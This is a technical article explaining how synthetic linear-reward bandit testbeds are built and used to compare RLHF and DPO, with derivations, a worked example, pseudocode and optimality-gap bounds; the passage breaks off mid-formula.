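# Synthetic Benchmarks for Preference-Based Policy Optimisation with Linear Rewards

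## Learning from preferences in a problem small enough to solve exactly

Preference-based policy optimisation trains a decision rule, or policy, on judgements that one outcome is better than another, rather than on numerical scores. Its best-known application is fine-tuning language models. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first uses the comparisons to fit a reward model, which scores each answer, and then trains the language model to earn high scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed DPO, which fits the language model to the comparisons in one step, without a separate reward model.

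Theorists who study these methods often check their results on a synthetic benchmark, or testbed. This is a simulated problem with a handful of possible actions, a reward that the experimenter chooses in advance, and preference labels from a random number generator. It involves no text, but the experimenter can score every learned policy exactly.

A language model cannot be scored exactly in practice. Rafailov and colleagues treat human preferences as the product of a latent reward that nobody can observe. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers ask for comparisons because absolute scores are hard to collect. Even with a perfect scoring function, computing a model's expected reward would mean averaging over every answer it could give, and *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster,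 Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) points out that the number of answers can be exponentially large. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (word pieces) allows about $10^{94}$ answers of twenty tokens. Evaluators therefore sample some answers and ask people or another model to judge them, which introduces both sampling error and the judge's error.

In a testbed the average is a short sum. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, write the value of a policy $\pi$ as

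$$V(\pi)=\sum_x \rho(x)\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,r^*(x,a),$$

where $x$ is a context, $\rho(x)$ its probability, $a$ an action and $r^*$ the true reward. Four contexts and four actions give sixteen terms. The best policy is just as easy to find: in each context, take the action with the highest reward. Its value minus the value of the learned policy is the optimality gap, and zero is a perfect score. If the contexts form a continuum, the outer sum has no finite form; Li, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Policy Optimization in RLHF*, then average over 5,000 sampled contexts. That leaves a little sampling error in the score but none in the reward.

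### Contexts, features and linear scores

The model is a contextual bandit, a one-step decision problem. The learner sees a context $x\sim\rho$, picks one action $a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)$, and receives a reward $r^*(x,a)$. The action does not affect the next context. For a language model, the context is a prompt and the action is a whole answer. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, justify this interpretation by pointing to OpenAI's training of InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, in which labellers ranked answers based only on the current prompt.

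A feature map $\phi(x,a)\in\mathbb{R}^d$ is a fixed function that turns a context and an action into a short vector of numbers. A linear reward is the inner product of that vector with a parameter vector:

$$r^*(x,a)=\phi(x,a)^\top\omega^*.$$

The reward is a weighted sum of the features. Suppose that the first feature counts the correct facts in an answer and the second gives its length in hundreds of words. With $\omega^*=(2,-1)$, each correct fact adds two points and each hundred words subtracts one. An answer with three facts in 200 words scores 4, and an answer with two facts in 100 words scores 3. The learner is given $\phi$ but not $\omega^*$. The reward must be linear in the features, but the features can be any function of context and action.

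A log-linear policy uses the same construction for probabilities. It has its own features $\psi(x,a)$, which may or may not equal $\phi(x,a)$, and its own parameter $\theta$:

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\theta^\top\psi(x,a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\theta^\top\psi(x,a'))}.$$

Every action gets a linear score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes that a tabular policy, which has a free parameter for each context–action pair, is the special case where $\psi$ is a one-hot vector with its single 1 in the position for that pair. With fewer parameters than pairs, the scores cannot all be set independently. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) derives that, for this class, the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)$ is $\psi(x,a)$ minus the policy's average feature vector in that context. A training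 step that makes one action more likely therefore also changes the probabilities of other actions, depending on how similar their features are. This coupling causes many of the failures in small testbeds.

### From rewards to comparisons

The Bradley–Terry model connects the hidden reward to the visible labels. The probability that $a$ beats $a'$ is the logistic function of the reward difference:

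$$P(a\succ a'\mid x)=\sigma\big(r^*(x,a)-r^*(x,a')\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The action with the higher reward is more likely to win a comparison, but its chance of winning is close to 50% when the two rewards are similar. The two answers above differ by one point, so the better one wins 73% of comparisons. If $\omega^*$ were twice as large, they would differ by two points and the better one would win 88%. A larger reward scale therefore makes the labels less noisy.

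The formula depends only on differences in reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any function of the context alone to the reward changes neither the distribution of preferences nor the optimal policy under the penalised objective defined below. A learner therefore cannot recover this part of the reward from comparisons, and does not need it to find the optimal policy.

The model is much older than machine learning from human feedback. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone developed a statistical basis for measuring attitudes by paired comparison in 1927, Ernst Zermelo studied essentially the same formula for tournament results in the 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952. Computer scientists later built duelling bandits on paired comparisons. In each round, the learner chooses two actions and sees only which one won, while trying to keep its total loss low.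 *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) describes a utility-based branch of that work, suited to large sets of actions, in which outcomes depend on a hidden score. RLHF theory adopted the hidden score, but its learner typically receives a fixed batch of $n$ comparisons instead of collecting labels as it chooses. Zhu and colleagues note that most theory on ranking treated the rewards of different actions as unrelated numbers. With a linear reward, a comparison between two actions can also give information about a third.

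### The penalised objective and its exact solution

Both RLHF and DPO start from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, in practice the language model as it stood before preference training. In testbeds it is often the uniform distribution over actions. The KL-regularised objective is

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\,a\sim\pi}\big[r(x,a)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x))\big].$$

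The objective rewards good actions and penalises departures from the reference policy, with weight $\beta$. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over actions drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a fitted reward model is accurate only near the data used to fit it, and an unconstrained policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

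For a fixed context the best policy has a closed form. Write the objective as a single sum and take out a factor of $-\beta$:

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\Big[r(x,a)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}\Big]=-\beta\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution. It only fails to sum to one, so divide it by its total, $Z(x)=\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)e^{r(x,a)/\beta}$, and call the result

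$$\pi^*(a\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,a)/\beta\big).$$

The objective in context $x$ then equals $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x)$. The last term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only at $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general theory of deep learning, describes $\pi^*$ as the reference policy tilted by exponentiated reward.

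The parameter $\beta$ controls how strong the tilt is. If the reference policy splits evenly between the two answers with rewards 4 and 3, the optimal policy picks the better answer 52.5% of the time at $\beta=10$, 73% at $\beta=1$, and more than 99.99% at $\beta=0.1$.

Because $J_\beta$ includes a penalty, the policy that maximises it is usually not the policy with the highest true reward. Nika et al. therefore distinguish the plain optimality gap from a regularised gap, which compares values of $J_\beta$. A method can maximise $J_\beta$ exactly and still have a positive plain gap. Shi et al. and Foster et al. score policies by the regularised objective, while Li et al. report the plain gap, so their numbers are not comparable.

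### Two-stage RLHF and DPO side by side

Let $(x_i,a_i^w,a_i^l)$ be the $i$-th comparison, with $a_i^w$ the winner and $a_i^l$ the loser. For a linear reward, the first stage of RLHF chooses the parameter that makes the observed labels most probable:

$$\hat\omega=\arg\min_\omega\;-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\big(\omega^\top[\phi(x_i,a_i^w)-\phi(x_i,a_i^l)]\big).$$

This is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences, a convex problem that standard software solves. In the second stage, the fitted reward $\phi^\top\hat\omega$ replaces $r$ in $J_\beta$, and the learner maximises this objective over the available policies. With a language model, that means repeatedly sampling answers and updating the policy with a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), whereas in a testbed the sum over actions can be computed exactly.

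DPO rests on reading the closed form backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of its own optimal policy:

$$r(x,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

For a language model $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer and expensive even to estimate. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards in the same context, and there $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. Putting a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ yields the DPO loss:

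$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_i^w\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i^w\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_i^l\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i^l\mid x_i)}\Big).$$

The quantity $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ acts as an implicit reward. Fitting it to the labels fits the policy at the same time.

For a log-linear policy the softmax denominators cancel too, and the expression inside $\sigma$ becomes

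$$\beta\,\theta^\top[\psi(x_i,a_i^w)-\psi(x_i,a_i^l)]-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i^w\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i^l\mid x_i)}.$$

Nika and colleagues omit the second $\beta$ from this expression, but it follows from the algebra. Under a uniform reference policy, the last term vanishes and the loss is convex. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses this loss, which is again logistic regression, but now on policy features.

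If in addition $\psi=\phi$, the two regressions are the same problem with $\omega=\beta\theta$. If the fit has a finite solution and no bound on the parameters excludes it, DPO returns $\hat\theta=\hat\omega/\beta$, which also solves RLHF's second stage exactly. The two methods then produce the same policy from the same comparisons, however few there are. A simulation in which their policies differ must break one of these conditions, for instance by giving the reward and the policy different features or by stopping the optimiser early.

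### Why a log-linear policy can stand for a language model

The usual justification for studying a softmax with a few parameters is that a transformer, the network behind current language models, has the same form when only its last layer is trained. The network turns the text so far into a vector, the embedding, and the last layer takes the inner product of that vector with a separate weight vector for each token in the vocabulary. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) writes the resulting next-token probabilities as $\operatorname{softmax}(\mathrm{emb}(x)^\top\mathrm{unemb}(y))$. If everything below the last layer is frozen, only the weight vectors are trainable, and the scores are linear in them. The model is then exactly a log-linear policy over next tokens, where $\theta$ is the weight vectors laid end to end and $\psi(x,a)$ is a vector with $\mathrm{emb}(x)$ in the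 block for token $a$ and zeros elsewhere.

Ramesh and colleagues make this argument for policies, noting that practitioners sometimes tune only the final layer. For rewards, Zhu and colleagues obtain $\phi$ by removing the last layer of a pre-trained model. Developers often build reward models in a similar way, which Rafailov and colleagues describe as adding one linear layer that outputs a single number on top of a language model. But reward training for InstructGPT could also change the layers underneath. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and hold $\phi$ fixed to simplify the analysis.

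The step from tokens to whole answers is less secure. A language model writes an answer one token at a time, and *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) gives the corresponding linear model, in which the $h$-th token has probability

$$\pi_{\theta}(a_h\mid x,a_{1:h-1})=\frac{\exp(\theta^\top\phi(x,a_{1:h}))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\theta^\top\phi(x,a_{1:h-1},a'))}.$$

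The probability of the answer is the product of these factors. Each factor has its own denominator, which depends on $\theta$ and on the tokens already written, so the denominators differ between answers and do not cancel in a comparison. The policy over whole answers is therefore generally not log-linear. Foster and colleagues call the log-linear class rich enough to capture models with all but the last layer frozen, but they also warn that a log-linear policy over whole answers may have no explicit token-by-token form. A model with all but the last layer frozen is exactly log-linear for a single choice, such as the next token, but only approximately so for an answer of many tokens. Whether fine-tuned models behave as if their features were frozen is a separate empirical question. Theorists still rely on the assumption; for example, *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, from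 November 2026, uses linear softmax policies.

### Realisable and misspecified classes

A model class is realisable if it contains the truth and misspecified otherwise. The distinction applies separately to rewards and policies. A reward class is realisable if some parameter reproduces $r^*$, up to differences that comparisons cannot reveal. A policy class is realisable if it contains the optimal policy $\pi^*$.

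In the example of facts and length, with a uniform reference policy and $\psi=\phi$, both the reward and the optimal policy are realisable. The true reward is linear in the features, and the closed form gives $\pi^*(a\mid x)\propto\exp(\phi(x,a)^\top\omega^*/\beta)$, a log-linear policy with $\theta=\omega^*/\beta$. Nika and colleagues prove more generally that the optimal policy is log-linear whenever the reward is linear, the reference policy is log-linear, and the policy features can express everything the reward features can.

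Removing length from the reward model's features makes the reward class misspecified. However much data it is trained on, the model gives the same score to an answer with three facts in 200 words and one with three facts in 600 words, although their true rewards are 4 and 0.

The policy class can also be misspecified when the reward model is not. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1, a uniform reference policy, and policies proportional to $(e^\theta,e^{-\theta},1)$. The optimal policy makes the second response most likely and the third least likely. A positive $\theta$ makes the second response least likely, and a negative $\theta$ makes the first least likely, so no value of $\theta$ produces the optimal order. A reward model with one number per response would represent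 the rewards exactly.

DPO's derivation fails here because it obtains $\pi^*$ by searching over all probability distributions. Gopalan and colleagues stress that a language model with far fewer parameters than possible answers cannot represent every distribution. Shi and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and exact optimisation, RLHF and DPO reach the same value when the reward and policy classes are both realisable. When only the policy class is misspecified, RLHF still finds the best policy in the class, but DPO can find a worse one.

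## How a testbed is built, with one worked through by hand

To build a testbed, an experimenter first defines the problem by choosing a distribution of contexts, a number of actions, a feature map and a true parameter. The data then come from a policy that supplies pairs of actions and a rule that labels them. The learner needs a reference policy, a penalty strength $\beta$, a number of comparisons $n$ and a solver. Any of these settings can affect which method looks better.

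The linear bandit of Li and colleagues is small enough to show what each choice does. The context $x$ is uniform on $[0,1]$, the actions are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and

$$\phi(x,a)=\Big((a+1)\cos\pi x,\ \frac{\sin\pi x}{a+1}\Big),\qquad \omega^*=(1,2).$$

The reward is therefore $r^*(x,a)=(a+1)\cos\pi x+2\sin\pi x/(a+1)$. The rewards, thresholds and policy values below are calculations from these formulas, not figures from the paper.

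### Four rewards and a threshold

| Context $x$ | Action 0 | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.59 | 3.18 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.71 | −0.71 | −1.65 | −2.47 | 0 |

Only actions 0 and 3 are ever best, including at contexts between those in the table. With $k=a+1$, the reward is $k\cos\pi x+(2\sin\pi x)/k$. The first term is linear in $k$, and the second is convex because $\sin\pi x$ is never negative on $[0,1]$. The reward is therefore convex in $k$, so it is largest at an endpoint, $k=1$ or $k=4$.

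Actions 3 and 0 tie where $4\cos\pi x+\tfrac12\sin\pi x=\cos\pi x+2\sin\pi x$. This simplifies to $3\cos\pi x=\tfrac32\sin\pi x$, or $\tan\pi x=2$, so $x\approx0.352$. Action 3 is best below that point and action 0 above it, so the four-action problem reduces to finding one threshold.

A learner with the right features and an estimate $\hat\omega=(\hat\omega_1,\hat\omega_2)$, both components positive, switches actions where $\tan\pi x=4\hat\omega_1/\hat\omega_2$, so its policy depends only on the ratio of the two weights. An estimate of $(1,1)$ has half the true second weight and moves the threshold to 0.422. The optimality gap is still only 0.025, because the two actions have similar rewards at the values of $x$ where the learner picks the wrong one.

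The best policy has an average reward of 1.86, compared with 1.27 for always choosing action 0 and 0.66 for choosing uniformly at random. A method with a gap of 0.59 from the best policy therefore does no better than always choosing action 0, which ignores the context.

### What the problem definition makes easy or hard

**Contexts.** A scalar context drawn uniformly is easy to sample and average over. But the reward changes continuously with $x$, so the best action can change only where two actions tie. Near the tie at $x = 0.352$, a label comparing actions 0 and 3 is almost equally likely to favour either one. Such ties violate the assumption, made in some theorems, of a minimum gap between the best and second-best actions. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) requires this gap. Its simulation draws a fixed bank of 20,000 contexts from a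 five-dimensional cube, then tries random problems until one has a gap of at least 0.2 in every context in the bank. The 47th candidate passed, with a smallest gap of 0.27 and an average gap of 1.90.

Besides enforcing an assumption, that screening probably leaves a problem in which a single action is best nearly everywhere in the cube, so a learner could do well without using the context. If the best action changed somewhere inside the cube, some of the 20,000 contexts would almost certainly lie near the tie, and the screening would have rejected the problem.

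**Actions.** Four actions form six pairs, and 20 comparisons can cover them all. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues, 2024) includes a problem with 50 actions, which form 1,225 pairs, so a learner must infer most of the preferences from features the actions share.

**Features.** With the trigonometric map, the context $x$ determines which parameter a comparison can reveal. Labels carry information only about $\omega_1$ at $x=0$, where the sine is zero, and only about $\omega_2$ at $x=0.5$, where the cosine is zero.

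In a second version of their bandit, Li and colleagues swap the sine and cosine in the policy's features:

$$\psi(x,a)=\Big((a+1)\sin\pi x,\ \frac{\cos\pi x}{a+1}\Big).$$

With these features, a policy that favours action 3 near $x=0$ and action 0 near $x=1$ cannot switch directly between them at $x=0.352$, because any switch before $x=0.5$ has to pass through actions 2 and 1. The best deterministic rule of this kind chooses action 3 up to about 0.37, action 2 up to 0.43, action 1 up to 0.48 and action 0 after that. Its gap is about 0.08, and more data cannot remove it because the policy class is misspecified, even though the reward class is realisable.

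The direction of the true parameter $\omega^*$ sets the threshold, and its length sets the label noise. A change of sign alters the problem more than a change of length does. With $\omega^*=(1,-2)$, the reward is concave in $a+1$, and each of the four actions is best for some contexts.

### Labels and the pairs behind them

At $x=0.25$, action 3 has an advantage of $3.18-2.12=1.06$ over action 0, so under the Bradley–Terry rule action 3 wins with probability $\sigma(1.06)=74\%$. At $x=0.75$, action 0 has an advantage of 3.18 over action 3 and wins 96% of the time.

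The noise limits how well any reward model can match the labels. Even the true reward agrees with only about 74% of them, averaged over contexts and pairs of distinct actions. Li and colleagues report that their fitted reward models reach a training accuracy of 60% to 80%, which should be compared with that 74% rather than with 100%.

A simulator could remove the noise by always declaring the higher-reward action the winner. But then multiplying $\omega^*$ by ever larger numbers would keep lowering the logistic loss, so the fit would have no finite solution.

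The policy that supplies the pairs determines how informative $n$ comparisons are. Li and colleagues draw actions uniformly, which eventually covers every pair. If the two draws are independent, a quarter of the pairs contain the same action twice and carry no information, leaving about 15 useful comparisons out of 20. A less even policy can do much worse. The second feature differs by $0.75\sin\pi x$ between actions 0 and 3, but by only $0.083\sin\pi x$ between actions 2 and 3. A dataset that compared only actions 2 and 3 would therefore need tens of times as many labels to estimate $\omega_2$ equally well.

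### Reference policy, penalty, sample size and solver

A uniform reference policy keeps the DPO loss simple. Mei and colleagues instead use a softmax reference policy with randomly drawn parameters, and generate the data from that same policy. The penalised optimum is still log-linear, but the learner now starts from a policy that arbitrarily favours some actions, which is closer to starting from a language model that already gives some answers higher probability than others.

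Li and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01. The penalised optimum then puts more than 99% of its probability on the better action even 0.005 from the threshold, so the penalised and plain objectives almost agree. They differ more at $\beta=1$, where the penalised optimum in the context $x=0$ would choose action 3 only 64% of the time, although that action's reward is a full point above the next best.

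Mei and colleagues use $\beta=1$ in most of their synthetic experiments and $\beta=5$ in one. They say they chose these values to make the differences between methods easier to see. In their problem with rewards between 0 and 1, $\beta=1$ is a strong penalty because the optimal policy can raise an action's probability to at most $e\approx2.7$ times its probability under the reference.

A small $\beta$ puts the optimal policy parameters far from zero, so the solver may stop before reaching them. With matching features and a uniform reference, the exact penalised optimum for the true reward is $\theta=\omega^*/\beta=(100,200)$. Li and colleagues fit the reward with CVXPY, a standard package for convex problems, but they train the policy with AdaGrad, a gradient method that shrinks its steps as gradients accumulate, at a step size of 0.1. No AdaGrad update moves a parameter by more than the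 step size, so getting from 0 to 200 takes at least 2,000 updates and in practice many more. A run that stops at $(10,20)$ returns the exact optimum for $\beta=0.1$. Stopping early therefore has the effect of a stronger penalty than the experimenter chose.

Other experimenters make quite different compromises here:

- Mei and colleagues take 20 steps of AdamW, another gradient method, after each new batch of five comparisons, and 1,000 steps when the dataset is fixed.
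- *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (2024) trains a DPO policy with a single parameter per action for 20,000 steps of Adam.
- Kang refits the reward after every comparison, with at most 50 iterations of a bounded quasi-Newton method, and acknowledges that this is not the exact minimiser in his theorem. His bounds also confine every fitted parameter to $[0,1]$, the range that contains the true parameters, so the learner knows from the start that none of them is negative.

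With only 20 comparisons for two parameters, the result of each run depends heavily on chance. This suits a study of methods under scarce data, but the runs must be repeated. Ramesh and colleagues, who adapted this testbed to labellers from different groups, used 300 comparisons. They also rescaled the features, replacing $a+1$ with $a/8+1$ for eight actions, so that the multiplier ranges from 1 to less than 2 instead of from 1 to 4.

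### Three other recipes

**Random parameters.** If $\omega^*$ is picked by hand, readers may suspect that the result depends on that choice. *Adaptive Simulation Experiment for LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) draws the parameter from a Gaussian distribution and scales it to length one. The direction then varies between problems, while the length, one of the two things that set the label noise, stays fixed. Kang draws both the actions and a $5\times5$ parameter matrix $W^*$ with entries between 0 and 1, and sets the reward to $x^\top W^*a$. This reward is still linear, and each of its 25 features is the product of one context coordinate and one action coordinate. Random draws make some problems much easier than others, and an average over problems can hide these differences.

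*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) places contexts on a unit sphere and draws a random parameter of length one. The experimenter separately sets the policy that supplies the data, the direction of the true value, and the size of a nuisance reward that depends only on the context. The nuisance reward cancels when a learner compares two actions in the same context, but it interferes with a learner that fits individual scores. The experimenter can therefore increase the nuisance reward alone and see which method performs worse.

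**Features from a fixed random network.** In the 50-action problem of Mei and colleagues, the context is a pair of standard normal numbers. A small neural network takes the context and a one-hot code for the action, and the features are the ten outputs of its hidden layer, each between −1 and 1. The true parameter has ten entries drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$. Nobody can find the best policy by hand, and the problem has none of the symmetry that reduces the trigonometric bandit to a threshold.

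The network never changes, however, and both the reward and the policy use its output, so the learner faces the same logistic regression as before, in ten dimensions. Testing whether a method can learn features requires a trainable network. Li and colleagues' code repository, *policy optimization* (2023), has a separate script for their second bandit, which uses neural function approximation.

**Tabular policies.** Feature mismatch cannot arise with a tabular policy, which can match any policy that gives every action some probability. Mei and colleagues' simpler problem has a single context and ten actions, each with a reward drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$. The weakness of tabular testbeds is that a comparison in one context gives no information about any other, whereas a log-linear policy must share parameters across all contexts. *Policy Regret for Embedding Model Routing* (2026) describes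 the log-linear class as much harder than the tabular one. Success with a tabular policy is therefore weak evidence that a method will work for policies with shared features.

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) uses a table of ten contexts by ten responses, but the learner's goal is to match a randomly drawn target policy $\pi^*$. The probability that one response beats another depends directly on $\pi^*$, which amounts to a reward of $\gamma\log\pi^*(a\mid x)$ for a constant $\gamma$. The score is the KL divergence from the target to the learned policy. A policy that always picks the top response, which would be perfect in Li and colleagues' bandit, would therefore score very poorly.

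According to the paper, RLHF stays tied to the reference when $\beta$ is fixed and collapses onto a few responses when $\beta$ shrinks to zero. The reported results use the best $\beta$ from a wide range for each method and each $n$. This helps every method, since picking the best value requires knowing the target.

### Which assumptions survive

Theorems about these methods usually assume limits on size. Nika and colleagues assume finitely many contexts and actions, feature vectors of length at most 1, rewards in $[0,1]$, and a bound on the length of the parameters. The ranges in this table follow from the recipes above and were not taken from the papers.

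| Recipe | Longest feature vector | Range of rewards | Features bounded by 1? | Rewards in [0,1]? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigonometric map | 4 | −4 to 4.03 | no | no |
| Random $5\times5$ matrix | at most 5 | 0 to at most 25 | not guaranteed | not guaranteed |
| Random tanh network | below 3.2 | between −10 and 10 | not guaranteed | not guaranteed |
| Tabular, uniform rewards | 1 | 0 to 1 | yes | yes |
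| Tabular, random target policy | 1 | 0 or less, with no fixed lower limit | yes | no |

The trigonometric bandit can be made to meet the first condition by dividing the features by 4 and multiplying $\omega^*$ by 4, which leaves every reward unchanged. But the parameter then has length 8.9, and guarantees often depend steeply on that length. The bound that Mei and colleagues prove for learning with fresh comparisons includes a factor $\exp(2C+C/\beta)$, where $C$ bounds the length of the parameter. With $C=8.9$ and $\beta=0.01$, the factor is around $10^{396}$, so the bound applies to the testbed but is too large to predict anything about it.

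Forcing the rewards into $[0,1]$ changes the problem, because if no two rewards differ by more than 1, no action can win more than 73% of its comparisons. In the trigonometric bandit, the most lopsided comparison is between actions 0 and 3 near $x=0.85$, where the better action wins 97% of the time. Adding 4 to every reward and dividing by 8.03 would satisfy the assumption, though it would require an extra constant feature. The better action would then win that same comparison only 60% of the time, so the learner would need far more labels to find the same threshold.

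Some experimenters build the theorem's conditions into the generator. *Logistic Bandits with $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{dT})$ Regret without Context Diversity Assumptions* (2026) studies a related problem in which each action succeeds or fails with a logistic probability. Its simulator limits the feature vectors and the true parameter to length at most 1 and requires the logistic function to have a slope of at least 0.05. The slope requirement is redundant because scores between −1 and 1 already keep the slope above 0.196. The simulation matches the paper's theorem closely, but it covers only fairly noisy feedback, in which no action succeeds more than about 73% of the time.

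### One complete run

The pseudocode below follows the settings of Li and colleagues and trains three policies on the same labels. Two use two-stage RLHF, one with the 20 labelled contexts and the other with 200 new unlabelled ones. The third uses DPO, which needs only the comparisons. Li and colleagues print a plus sign before the KL penalty in their maximisation, but it should be a minus sign, which the pseudocode uses.

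```text
SETTINGS
  actions A = {0, 1, 2, 3};  omega_star = (1, 2)
  phi = reward features;     psi = policy features (equal to phi, or swapped)
  beta = 0.01;  n = 20;  m = 200;  n_test = 5000
  reference policy = uniform on A
  r(x, a) = omega_star . phi(x, a)
  pi_theta(a | x) = exp(theta . psi(x, a)) / sum_b exp(theta . psi(x, b))

1. DRAW THE COMPARISONS
  for i = 1 to n:
      x[i] ~ Uniform(0, 1)
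      a, b ~ Uniform(A)
      p = sigmoid( r(x[i], a) - r(x[i], b) )
      with probability p:  win[i] = a, lose[i] = b
      otherwise:           win[i] = b, lose[i] = a

2. FIT THE REWARD MODEL (convex solver)
  omega_hat = the w that minimises
      -(1/n) * sum_i log sigmoid( w . [phi(x[i], win[i]) - phi(x[i], lose[i])] )

3. OPTIMISE A POLICY AGAINST THE REWARD MODEL (gradient ascent)
  function OPTIMISE(contexts):
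      return the theta that maximises the average over x in contexts of
          sum_a pi_theta(a | x) * [ omega_hat . phi(x, a)
                                    - beta * log( 4 * pi_theta(a | x) ) ]
  theta_1 = OPTIMISE( x[1], ..., x[n] )
  theta_2 = OPTIMISE( m new draws from Uniform(0, 1) )

4. FIT DPO DIRECTLY (no reward model; the uniform reference cancels)
  theta_3 = the theta that minimises
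      -(1/n) * sum_i log sigmoid( beta * theta . [psi(x[i], win[i])

- psi(x[i], lose[i])] )

5. SCORE EACH POLICY WITH THE TRUE REWARD
  test = n_test new draws from Uniform(0, 1)
  for theta in {theta_1, theta_2, theta_3}:
      gap = average over x in test of
            [ max_a r(x, a) - sum_a pi_theta(a | x) * r(x, a) ]
      record gap

Repeat steps 1 to 5 with new random seeds and average the gaps.
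```

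## What the theorems predict and how simulations test the rates

Theorems about preference learning usually give an upper bound on the optimality gap in terms of the number of comparisons $n$, the number of features $d$ and the penalty strength $\beta$. The bound predicts how fast the gap should shrink when one of these quantities changes, which simulations can test. The main results assume a fixed batch of comparisons with Bradley–Terry labels. Other bounds cover learners that collect comparisons as they go and preferences that drift over time.

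### An accurate reward fit can still give a bad policy

Zhu and colleagues begin with the first stage of RLHF, the logistic regression on feature differences. They assume a linear reward, features of length at most $L$ and a parameter of length at most $B$. If the comparisons cover every direction of the parameter, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the maximum-likelihood estimate satisfies

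$$\|\hat\omega-\omega^*\|_{\Sigma}\le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\kappa^2 n}},\qquad \Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Delta_i\Delta_i^\top .$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the feature difference in comparison $i$, $C$ is an unspecified constant, and $\kappa=1/(2+e^{LB}+e^{-LB})$ is the slope of the logistic function at $LB$. The left-hand side is the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward differences over the pairs in the data. In the proof, the gradient of the loss at the true parameter is small because it is an average of $n$ independent noise terms. The loss also curves upwards in every direction that the data cover, so its minimum cannot be far from the true parameter.

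However, the policy may choose actions that the data hardly cover. Zhu and colleagues prove that for some linear bandit with four actions and some way of sampling pairs, the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest fitted reward, has an expected gap of at least 0.1 for every $n>1$.

A smaller example, which is not from the paper, shows how this can happen. Three actions have true rewards 0.5, 0 and −1, and one-hot features. Of $n$ comparisons, $n-1$ are between actions 1 and 2, and the last is between actions 2 and 3. Action 3 wins that last comparison with probability $\sigma(-1)$, or 27%. When it wins, the fit raises its estimated reward as far as the limit on the parameters allows. If that limit is loose, the greedy policy then picks action 3 and loses 1.5, so the expected loss is about 0.40 however large $n$ becomes. The reward bound still holds because the bad estimate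 is one of $n$ terms in an average, so an error of 4 points on that pair adds only $4/\sqrt n$ to the root-mean-square error.

The remedy is pessimism. The learner forms a confidence set of all parameters close enough to $\hat\omega$ and scores each policy by the lowest value that any parameter in the set gives it. Suppose that the set contains $\omega^*$. Then the chosen policy's score cannot exceed its true value, and it is at least as high as the optimal policy's score. The gap is therefore no larger than the amount by which pessimism undervalues the optimal policy:

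$$\text{gap}\le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\kappa^2 n}}\;\Big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\big(\mathbb{E}_x[\phi(x,\pi^*(x))]-v\big)\Big\|_2 ,$$

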